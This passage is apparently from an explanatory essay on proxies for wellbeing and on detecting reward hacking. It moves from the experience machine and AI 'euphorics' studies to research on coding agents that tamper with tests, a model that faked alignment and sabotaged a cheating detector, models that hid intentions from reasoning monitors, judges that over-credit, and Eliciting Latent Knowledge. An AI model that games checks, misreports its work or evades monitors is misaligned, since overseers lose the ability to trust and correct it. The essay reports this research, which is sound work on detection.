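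Nozick thought there were good reasons to refuse. People want to do certain things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine would confine them to a world made by people, with no contact with anything deeper. If these reasons bear on how well a life goes, then hedonism, the theory that a person's wellbeing depends only on her pleasure and pain, is false.

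A hedonist can reply that refusing the machine doesn't show it would be bad for the person who refuses. A father might stay outside because he feels he owes it to his children, while accepting that he would be better off inside. Nozick tries to exclude such motives, but readers may be unable to set them aside, just as they may keep worrying that the machine will break down.

Another reply accepts that people care about reality, but holds that they learned to. Real friends and true beliefs have nearly always been a more dependable source of pleasure than illusions, so people have come to want them for their own sake, even in a story where the illusion would be more pleasant. On this view, pleasure is the real goal and reality is a proxy for it, and someone who refuses the machine has mistaken the proxy for the goal.

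Felipe De Brigard tested a third explanation, that people refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), he reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine by mistake and could return to reality.

| What participants learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
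|---|---|
| In a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing except that it was different | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared about reality as much as Nozick thought, most of the students should have left for Monaco. But the result doesn't prove that the students' attachment to the status quo was a mistake. Leaving meant losing everyone they had known, and they may have cared about those people more than about being rich. The prison result shows only that other things can matter more to people than reality, which Nozick could accept.

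In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the choice. When he gave people a scenario like Nozick's, 84% refused to plug in. He then asked what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had enjoyed himself far more than he had outside it. This time 55% chose the machine.

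So a good deal of the usual refusal probably comes from attachment to one's present life, or from some other feature of the original story. But if everyone judged a life only by how it feels, nearly all of Weijers's participants should have chosen the machine for the stranger, and 45% did not. The experiments weaken Nozick's argument without giving hedonists the agreement they would need to settle the matter. (A majority wouldn't prove either side right, of course, but the argument relies on people sharing Nozick's reaction.)

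### Pleasure, desires and lists

Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether AI systems could have wellbeing, distinguishes theories on which pleasures share a distinctive feel from theories on which an experience is pleasant because of the person's attitude to it. Most philosophers of wellbeing reportedly favour the second kind. An engineer building a perfect pleasure meter would have to choose between them, because the first kind requires measuring a sensation and the second requires measuring whether the person likes or wants what she is experiencing.

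Desire theories drop the requirement that anything must feel good and hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. A resident who wants her daughter to visit doesn't get what she wants from a flawless simulation of her daughter, even if she never discovers the difference. This explains why many people would be worse off in the experience machine, and why someone who wanted to spend her life in it might be better off there.

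But a machine could satisfy more desires by creating ones that are easy to satisfy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but makes its user wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which is always at hand. If wellbeing were the sum of satisfied desires, becoming addicted would greatly improve the user's life. Parfit found this implausible and suggested counting only what people want for their lives as a whole. Other desire theorists count only what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Both changes make the theory more believable, but they also make wellbeing harder to measure, because neither kind of desire can be inferred directly from what people choose on a given day.

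Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and health, and usually pleasure. A lifetime of bliss in a tank would therefore provide one of these goods but lack most of the others. Critics find it odd that something could improve a person's life when she has no interest in it. Someone also has to write the list without leaving out anything important, weigh its items against one another, and find a measure for each. A system that counted visits as a sign of friendship could raise the count by paying strangers to visit.

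### Making language models happy

Researchers have already tried to maximise a measure of happiness in language models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) studies what the researchers call functional wellbeing, meaning behaviour that would show things were going well or badly for a being with clear moral status. They tested 56 models. They offered each model many pairs of experiences and calculated from its choices how much it valued each one. They also asked models to rate their moods from 1 to 7 and observed their behaviour, including whether they ended a conversation when they could.

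These measures agreed more closely in larger models. The researchers also found a zero point that separated experiences the models treated as good from those they treated as bad. Creative work and writing good news scored above zero, while tedious tasks and users' attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules scored below it.

The researchers then searched for inputs that a model would prefer to almost anything else, which they called euphorics. Their only signal came from asking the model "what do you prefer, A or B", as Richard Ren, one of the researchers, described it (Gioino, 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*). To make an image, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to strengthen the model's preference for it.

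The finished images look like static to people, but the models described them as kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, and a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. A text that the researchers optimised for Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists warm sunlight, children's laughter, a loved one's hand and soft grass under bare feet, though Qwen has no body. The inputs that scored highest on a measure of the models' own happiness were depictions of human happiness, or static that the models described as such.

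*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed guide to the paper, reports that euphoric images ranked above at least 97% of 644 written descriptions, including one of a world where cancer is cured. The images raised the models' average rating of their own mood from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7. In another test, models chose repeatedly among four unlabelled options, one of which led to euphoric images. Over 100 rounds, three models chose that option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. An image optimised for one model had little or no effect on another.

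Researchers at the Center for AI Safety claim that models behave consistently as though they have wellbeing, and that the measures of it reflect something in common. Their best evidence is that optimising the models' choices also improved the models' reported moods and made their writing more cheerful, though the optimisation targeted neither. The researchers don't claim that the models are conscious or feel anything.

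That is good evidence that the measures are connected, but weaker evidence that they measure welfare. A euphoric drug in the tea would also make the residents smile more, report better moods and come back for another cup. Measures can rise together because life has improved or because something has affected whatever they all depend on. If a model writes cheerfully when it detects kittens, that may simply be because it has learned from human writing that people who see kittens tend to be cheerful. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that the apparent feelings might belong to a character the model is playing, in which case satisfying them could be the wrong goal.

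*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes stricter tests. Besides checking that several measures agree, researchers should check whether the supposed state predicts what a model does outside the setting that produced it. If they have changed a model's functional welfare by further training, they should also check that the trained model still differs from the original when both are given the same conversation history. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* adds that raising a model's welfare shouldn't damage its ability to register whether it is succeeding or failing. In the care home, a resident who feels wonderful all the time may not notice that her leg is infected. Similarly, an image that produces a good mood whatever the model is doing might fail this test, even though the euphorics did not noticeably lower scores on standard tests of ability.

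The researchers present mild use of euphorics as a practical way to make models happier, but they don't recommend maximising the measure without limit. The Center for AI Safety warns in its *ML Safety Newsletter 20* that "blindly maximizing AI preferences is unlikely to produce outcomes that are desirable to humans". In contrived choices, some models preferred a euphoric text to saving a human life.

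### Bad measures and disputed goals

The care home's system could raise its score in many ways, and the theories of wellbeing disagree about only some of them.

| What the system does | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds speckle to the video or demands smiles | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Coaches residents to answer 10 out of 10 | Failure | Failure | Failure |
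| Secretly puts a euphoric drug in the tea | Success, if the pleasure lasts | Failure for anyone who would object | Mostly failure |
| Gives the drug to a resident who understands it and wants it | Success, if the pleasure lasts | Success | Mostly failure |
| Simulates visits from a daughter who never comes | Success, if the resident enjoys them | Failure if she wants real visits | Mostly failure |
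| Serves a better lunch and helps the daughter to visit | Success | Success | Success |

The speckled video, the demanded smiles and the coached answers are failures of measurement. They don't improve anyone's life under any theory of wellbeing, so engineers can work on them without settling what wellbeing is. They could train a better recogniser or stop the system from talking to residents about the survey. The cake on Friday is harder to classify, because it skews the answers to a survey about the whole week but may also lead residents to remember that week fondly.

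The drug and the simulated visits are different because a perfect meter would correctly show that the residents feel happier. A hedonist would have to count this as success unless it led to less pleasure or more pain later. A careful hedonist would therefore still want the system to call a doctor for a resident with an infection, since dying of it would end all future pleasure. But if the drug were safe and the pleasure lasted, the hedonist could object only to the effects on other people, such as the daughter.

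Better measurement can't settle this disagreement. It would make the system more effective at something many people regard as a disaster, because an accurate measure of pleasure rewards giving people the drug more reliably than a smile recogniser does. Unless hedonism is true, the feeling of happiness is itself only a proxy for wellbeing.

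## How can the gap be detected?

An accurate measure of wellbeing that is too slow to use in training can still reveal the gap, because checking a system takes far fewer measurements than training one. A doctor can't grade every second of a care home's video, but she can spend an hour a month with each of 20 residents picked at random. Her assessment is a held-out measure, meaning one that is closer to the intended objective than the proxy is and plays no part in training. If the smile score rises for three months while her assessments get worse, that is evidence of a gap between the score and the residents' wellbeing.

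Small samples can miss rare harms. If the system is harming one resident in 100 across a chain of homes, 20 random examinations have only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 examinations.

A held-out measure also stops being held out once people optimise for it. If the managers try 50 versions of the system and keep the one the doctor rates highest, they are selecting for her errors as well as for good care. The managers also have to act on what the measure shows. The testers who thought OpenAI's sycophantic update felt slightly off were a held-out measure of a sort, but the company overruled them.

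### Watching two scores at once

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a small language model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for sounding like a lawyer, as measured by how many cases it cited, how many legal terms it used and how much it wrote. Its accuracy fell from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 7%.

Throughout training they also recorded a true score, which had no effect on the model: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. They then calculated the correlation between the two scores over a window of recent answers, moving the window along as training went on. If p is an answer's proxy score, v is its true score, and p̄ and v̄ are the averages within the window, the correlation is

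r = Σ(p − p̄)(v − v̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(v − v̄)²)

A value near 1 means that answers with higher proxy scores are reliably better, and a value near 0 means that the scores are no guide to which answers are better. In this study the value stayed near 0 and ended at −0.02. A developer tracking it could have rejected the proxy early on, but could not have used a value that stays near 0 to tell when the answers were starting to get worse.

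The rolling correlation can also miss a decline completely, because it only compares answers within the same window. Suppose the doctor rates three residents out of 10 in January and again in June:

| Month | Smile scores | Doctor's ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60, 70, 80 | 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
| June | 90, 92, 94 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |

The correlation is perfect in both months, although everyone is much worse off in June. The managers would need to watch the averages too.

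In the legal study, even the average true score would have hidden most of the damage. Before training, the model was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on 40%, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it was right on 7% and wrong on about 4%, for an average of about 0.035. The average fell only slightly because the model had mostly stopped giving answers, and the true score counted a missing answer as halfway between right and wrong. (The model had to put its answer last, and there was a limit on length. Since longer text earned more reward, the answer may simply have been cut off, and Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself.)

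They tried three other warning signs. One compares the proxy's gains with the true score's gains, using a conversion rate set during the first tenth of training, when the two are supposed to rise together. But accuracy on a separate set of questions had already fallen from 50% to 33% by the end of that period, so they were setting the rate while the model was getting worse.

Another rated how lawyerly each answer looked, from 0 to 1. It relied on the same features as the proxy, mainly length, so training raised these ratings too. Almost every answer ended up near the top of the scale, where the rating could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. A care home would have the same problem if it checked its smile recogniser against another one trained on the same photographs.

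The third checked whether citations had the form of real ones. A program found 12 case names in the trained model's answers to 84 test questions, and all 12 passed. But a case that doesn't exist can still have a well-formed name, so Sahoo and Shenk recommend looking citations up in a database of cases.

### Coding agents that pass their tests

The gap is easier to look for in software, because people can often tell whether a program does what they asked for. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs by itself. Developers often reward these agents for passing tests, which are short programs that check whether the code gives the expected results.

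METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, found OpenAI's model o3 cheating on programming tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes runs in which the model tampered with the scoring or found the stored answer instead of solving the problem. On one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On one task from another set, where it could see the whole scoring program, it eventually cheated in every run.

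METR's researchers looked for cheating by inspecting runs with suspiciously high scores and by having a second model read the records of runs and flag anything odd. When they compared the two methods on an older model, both found the same two cases, inspecting high scores found one more, and the second model found two more.

Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the two methods miss cases independently of each other, then

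estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 3 × 4 / 2 = 6

which suggests that one case escaped both methods. Such small numbers prove very little, and the independence is doubtful. A cheat subtle enough to escape one method is probably more likely to escape the other, so the true number could well be higher.

Another option is to ask the model. After o3 wrote a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

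Code can also pass its tests without cheating and still not be what people need. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two software projects without seeing the tests, and passed them in 38% of runs. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found that none was usable as it stood. The tests measured only whether the code worked, and even the four submissions that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own and often had poor documentation or formatting. A person would have needed about 26 minutes to fix each of those four.

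METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) was a larger study with better judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have turned down about half of the changes that passed the tests. They also turned down about a third of a sample of human-written changes that the same projects had accepted, so METR adjusted its figures for the maintainers' inconsistency. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and none of the models had the chance to revise its work after feedback, as a human programmer would. The study is therefore better evidence about the tests than about what agents can do now.

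### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Both of METR's ways of catching o3 needed someone to read the suspicious runs. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that adds two numbers, while a test passes only if the program returns 5 for 2 plus 2. The agents are told to follow the instructions and to stop if the tests are wrong, so any agent that passes has cheated.

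GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set based on real software projects, but only 2.9% in a similar set of short programming puzzles. On another set of puzzles, it cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under strict ones. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the tasks and on how the instructions are worded.

The impossible tasks are also useful for testing detectors, because researchers know that every pass involves cheating. Language models that read the agents' records caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles, but only 42–65% on the larger projects. The method is limited because an agent that cheats on impossible tasks may behave well on tasks that can be done honestly.

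Newer models still cheat, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of impossible coding problems and Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. When the instructions discouraged cheating, Opus 4.6's rate fell to 37.5% and Mythos Preview's to 20%.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports how often successive models cheat on ordinary benchmarks, counting a task if any attempt at it involved cheating. On one set of 104 tasks, the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 1.9% for GPT-5.1 to 68.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it rose from 1.3% for GPT-5.5 to 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's rates there rose less, from 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 4.5% for Opus 5, and from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3% for Fable 5.1. These rates would correspond to one, two or three tasks out of 67,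 so the increases for Anthropic's models may be chance. The rates also depend on which loopholes each task leaves open, and the researchers don't treat them as fixed properties of the models.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that, across 20 tasks attempted mostly by models from Chinese companies, more models tended to cheat on tasks at the edge of what they could solve. The researchers concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problems users reported earlier, but they tested only Opus 4.8, not its successor.

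### What a detected cheat may be a sign of

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also learn more harmful behaviour. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. Around the time it learned to cheat, it also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded, such as faking agreement with its trainers' goals and cooperating with malicious requests. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

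Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the problem was gone. The documents gave the model a head start, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen without them. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a related experiment in which models trained on examples of low-stakes cheating then cheated in new settings and sometimes misbehaved more broadly.

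METR warns that penalising a model whenever a detector catches it cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the detector misses. Suppose a model cheats 100 times, 80 times crudely and 20 times subtly, and the detector catches 90% of crude cheats and 10% of subtle ones, or 74 in total. If penalties then eliminate the crude cheats but the subtle ones rise to 60, the detector catches only 6. Detected cheating has fallen by 92%, but actual cheating has fallen by only 40%.

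In 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that a monitor that could read a model's written reasoning caught more cheating than one that could see only its actions. But after they used the first monitor's verdicts in training, the model learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning and continued to cheat.

### Following the work to its users

A developer can also look further along the chain from the proxy to whatever the proxy is for. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, did this for AI coding tools, using records from more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared each programmer who adopted a tool with a similar programmer from the same week a year earlier. These are their estimates for people who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone:

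| What they counted | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

With the tools, the number of lines of code rose 17-fold and commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Judging the tools by lines of code would therefore have overstated their effect on productivity.

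The researchers also found that the number of new apps in app stores had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in those three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

This doesn't mean that the tools were gaming anything. Demirer and colleagues think people have become the bottleneck, since somebody still has to review the code, test it and decide what to release. New apps may also be no worse than earlier ones but competing for the same limited attention. The study's data ended in early 2026, perhaps too soon for some of the benefits to appear. Ratings and downloads are also only proxies for how much an app helps anyone.

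Measures further down the chain are usually harder to raise without doing some good, but they arrive late and have many causes. Hospital admissions over a year would be a much better measure for a care home than smiles, but by the time the figures came in, it might be hard to tell whether the system, a flu outbreak or a new doctor had caused any change.

### Checking the judge

Language models now do much of the detection. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes current ways of measuring reward hacking as underdeveloped, partly because they often depend on a model reading the record of an agent's actions afterwards. Such a judge can fail in the same way as the original proxy, by giving credit for work that only looks successful.

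Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured how often this happens. Their agents handled simulated customer-service requests. A program could check the final state of the database to see whether each request had gone through, but the judge saw only the record of what the agent had done and been told.

They compared general instructions for the judge with improved ones. To improve the instructions, they showed a model some of the judge's mistakes along with the true outcomes, had it rewrite the instructions, and kept the version under which the judge's verdicts best matched the true outcomes on other runs. They then tested both versions on 62 new runs, of which 10 had succeeded.

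| Judge's instructions | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it passed | Share of passed runs that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 9 of 52 | 2 of 10 | 18% |
| Improved | 6 of 52 | 2 of 10 | 25% |

In one run, the booking system rejected a payment because the amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer the flight was booked. The judge with general instructions passed this run. With the improved instructions, the judge caught it and two others, which reduced false passes by a third, although three runs are only weak evidence.

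The last column is more worrying, because a pass from the original judge hardly raised the chance that a run had succeeded above the overall rate of about 16%. A developer who trained an agent on the runs this judge passed would have used mostly failures. The judge did even worse on a shopping task, where it passed 23 of 47 failed runs with the general instructions and 22 with the improved ones. It was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and current leading models should do better. But accuracy is a poor measure of the improvement, because a judge that marked all 62 runs as failures would have been right 84% of the time.

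Researchers can test a judge even when the truth is unavailable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes evaluator stress tests, in which researchers change an answer's formatting while keeping its content, then damage the content while keeping the formatting. If the judge's score responds mainly to the formatting, it is rewarding appearances. These tests work only for features that researchers think to vary. The survey also reports that judges detect subtle cheating more easily when they compare a group of runs side by side than when they see each run alone.

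### A camera that still shows the diamond

All these methods need at least one measure that the system hasn't corrupted. In the hardest case, every measure is convincing but wrong. For example, the camera shows cheerful residents, the medical records look normal and the daughter's weekly report is reassuring.

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, published a report on this problem called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In it, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined a machine that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the machine, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. The machine then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor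 may have to represent the theft somewhere in its network, even though the video doesn't show it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted to extract this latent knowledge.

Their starting point was to train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would supply the correct answers for training in cases where they could tell what had happened. But at least two kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. One translates what the predictor represents into an answer, and the other gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe.

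| What happened | What the camera shows | Translator's answer | Answer a viewer would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond openly stolen | Empty stand | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, picture left behind | Diamond | No | Yes |

This is the same underdetermination as in Yudkowsky's example of two ways to sort smiles, but it is harder to fix because people cannot correctly label a deception that has fooled them.

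Designers could prefer the simpler of the two reporters, but it might be the wrong one. If the predictor represents the vault very differently from how people think of it, translating that representation could be harder than predicting what a viewer would believe. More sensors would help against an ordinary thief, but a machine that can fool one sensor might be able to fool them all. The Alignment Research Center paid out $274,000 in prizes for ideas in early 2022 without finding a solution. It was looking for a method that would work in every case it could imagine. That is a very demanding standard, and a method that fails in some imaginary network may still work on real ones.

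*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, a 2023 paper by Fabien Roger and colleagues, made a version of this problem testable. It introduced four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of whether something happened. Sometimes all the measurements were positive because it had happened, and sometimes because of tampering. The task was to tell these cases apart using a language model trained to predict the measurements. Several techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none came close to solving them all.

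Other researchers have had more success by looking inside networks. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained probes, simple formulas that read a network's internal activity, to pick out the true answer. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference between the models' truthful and untruthful settings, on a standard measure of how well a score separates true from false. On questions harder than those it was trained on, it still recovered 75%. This suggests that real networks often keep a usable record of the truth while giving a different answer.

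In 2025 a group at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that automated investigators struggle to combine findings from tools that inspect a model's internals into an explanation, and often do better by steering the model's answers from outside.

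The survey also describes probes that can estimate how likely a model is to be cheating while it is still writing, whatever it writes in its reasoning. Examining a model's internal activity may even help with models that behave better when they recognise a test. When researchers altered the internal activity linked to that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour changed by up to 20 percentage points.

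In all these experiments, the researchers could tell whether a method worked because they had built the deception themselves or could check for it independently. A care home that relied on a probe would have no such check during a real deception. It could test the probe by secretly playing recorded footage to some of its own cameras. That would show whether the probe detects tricks the staff can think of, but the system may find others.

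## How can the specification be improved?

Designers who discover a gap between a proxy and their goal can try to find out more precisely what the goal was. They can also keep the flawed proxy and limit the harm it does. Finding the goal is hard because a set of examples can fit more than one goal, as in Yudkowsky's puzzle, where the same training images fit two ways of sorting smiles. A machine could work out both ways and then prompt a person to pick the one its designers meant.

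### Happy faces with captions

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces HappyFaces, a small test of this idea built by the start-up Aligned AI. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled training images, every smiling face is marked HAPPY and every other face is marked SAD, so an algorithm could be learning either to recognise smiles or to read the words. If it is later given a frowning face marked HAPPY, the right answer depends on which of these its designers wanted. An ordinary network might well classify the image by the text, which is more prominent than the expression.

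The algorithm also gets unlabelled images containing all four combinations of face and word. It must use these to produce two classifiers, one for faces and one for text, without being told which combination each image shows. A person then answers one question, such as whether the frowning face marked HAPPY counts as happy. The answer identifies the goal, so it also determines how to classify all the other conflicting images.

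The test gets harder as conflicting images make up a smaller share of the unlabelled set, which Aligned AI calls the mix rate. Its own method classified 92.5% of the test images correctly at a mix rate of 10%, and scored 0.903 out of 1 when averaged over mix rates from 0 to 30%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a pair of classifiers can reach 0.75 by getting right the half of the test images whose face and word match and guessing on the rest.

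Aligned AI compared its method with one that *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) had tested on similar problems. The paper's main example is a set of photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. The method trains two classifiers to fit the labelled photographs, while pushing their answers on unlabelled photographs towards statistical independence, so that knowing one answer doesn't help to predict the other. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree about everything while relying on the same feature. The method then asks a person to label a few of the photographs on which the classifiers differ most, such as one of a cow in the desert. In some experiments, four labels used this way worked better than 128 labels used for ordinary further training.

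Independence is the wrong target when conflicts are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 unlabelled faces have the wrong word on them. A perfect face classifier and a perfect text classifier would agree on the other 90. Two independent classifiers that each call half the images happy would agree on only about 50, so the perfect pair would have to make at least 40 mistakes between them to become independent. The method works best at a mix rate of around 50%, where the perfect pair is independent.

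One reader thought, in the comments, that the task was mostly a matter of clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups and find the two that also appear in the labelled set, leaving only two ways to assign the others. The same reader suspected that a system prepared for every way a concept might split would need more than two classifiers. Another reader asked what would stop a contestant from cropping each image so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. The reply was that this would be cheating, since it relies on knowing the two features in advance. But the first reader pointed out that a buyer of a safety product would want its makers to use whatever they know, and Aligned AI agreed. It saw the benchmark as a toy version of a tool that would help engineers notice when a deployed system's concepts had split.

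The cropping question shows how much easier HappyFaces is than the original problem. Its makers knew what its two features were, whereas nobody has a comparable list of features for happiness.

### Later results

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, connected with Aligned AI, that doesn't aim for independence. The user sets a minimum mix rate, say 10%. Training then makes the classifiers disagree more confidently on the 10% of unlabelled images where they already disagree most, and does not push them to disagree on the rest.

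They tested ACE on six datasets, but not on HappyFaces. It beat the earlier methods when the minimum was correct and reasonably close to the true mix rate, but did poorly when there were fewer conflicts than it assumed. On Waterbirds, a collection of photographs in which water birds usually appear against water, ordinary training got 51% right for the hardest combination of bird and background. ACE got 71% with its minimum set at 50%, and Lee and colleagues' method got 68%. The difference between those two is too small to mean much, given how much the results varied between runs.

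A method's score on one such dataset does little to predict its score on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares methods across several benchmarks and finds that results on Waterbirds and on another benchmark, NICO++, are negatively correlated. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that the older methods could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the mix rate moved away from the one that suited them. Switching from the best network to the second best could lower accuracy by up to 20 points. They saw no meaningful improvement from using more than two classifiers, which suggests that adding more is not a promising way to cover every possible split.

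The same idea can apply to a system that acts. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used a simple video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and gave no further rewards. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels, produced both candidate goals, and showed a person one image typical of each. The person chose between the two, which supplied one bit of information.

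| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent sometimes jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with only half of the 50 examples. The researchers called the wider problem solvable, but one game with two obvious candidate goals is limited evidence for that, and their best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

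Pursuing the average worked in the game because an agent can usually get the coin and go right in the same level, but it would work badly for happiness. Suppose a machine has 1,000 units of resources, and that making one person happy uses 100 while making a video of a happy person uses 1. To maximise the average of the two counts, it would make 1,000 videos and nobody happy. If it maximised their product instead, it would use half the units on each and produce 500 videos and five happy people, which is wasteful but much better than making nobody happy.

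Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on the stolen-diamond problem, in which a system may tamper with the measurements that people rely on. They didn't need to ask a person which of the two classifiers was right, because tampering only makes bad outcomes look good. Wherever the classifiers disagreed, the one that output "no" was right. On the diamond dataset, ACE came within 1% of the best existing technique but did not beat it, and it did so without using any measurements that might have been tampered with.

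All these methods assume that the unlabelled data contain cases where the candidate goals conflict. A camera in the care home's lounge would record some, such as a screen showing laughing strangers with its frame in view. It would record no molecular smiley faces, because none exist yet. The person who answers the question must also be able to tell the cases apart, and if the footage fills the whole picture, she sees only the same pixels as the machine. Daniels and colleagues also acknowledge that classifiers can learn to disagree about an irrelevant feature and never find the one that people meant.

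### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, starts with how a designer writes a reward rather than with the data. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and usually checks that it works in them. The machine should therefore treat the reward as good evidence of the designer's goal in those situations and weak evidence elsewhere.

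Suppose the care home's designer pictured a system that could only change the menu. A good lunch brings 4 points of smiles, 4 of happiness and 1 of quiet. A dull lunch brings 1 point of smiles, 1 of happiness and 4 of quiet. She could have told the system to maximise smiles or to maximise quiet, and she chose smiles. The method assumes that she was more likely to write a reward if it led to good results by her own standards:

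P(stated reward | true goal) ∝ e^(value, by the true goal, of what that reward leads to)

If she wanted happiness, rewarding smiles would get her the good lunch, worth 4, and rewarding quiet would get her the dull one, worth 1. The chance that she would choose smiles is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 95%. It is the same if she wanted smiles for their own sake, but only 5% if she wanted quiet. If the three goals were equally likely to begin with, the probabilities are now about 49% for happiness, 49% for smiles and 2% for quiet. The machine has learned that she probably didn't want quiet, but it hasn't learned whether she wanted smiles or happiness.

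If the system is then given access to the medicine cabinet, sedating the residents would produce many smiles and perfect quiet but leave them slightly worse off.

| Possible goal | Probability | Good lunch | Sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, however caused | 49% | 4 | 10 |
| Residents' happiness | 49% | 4 | −1 |
| A quiet lounge | 2% | 1 | 10 |

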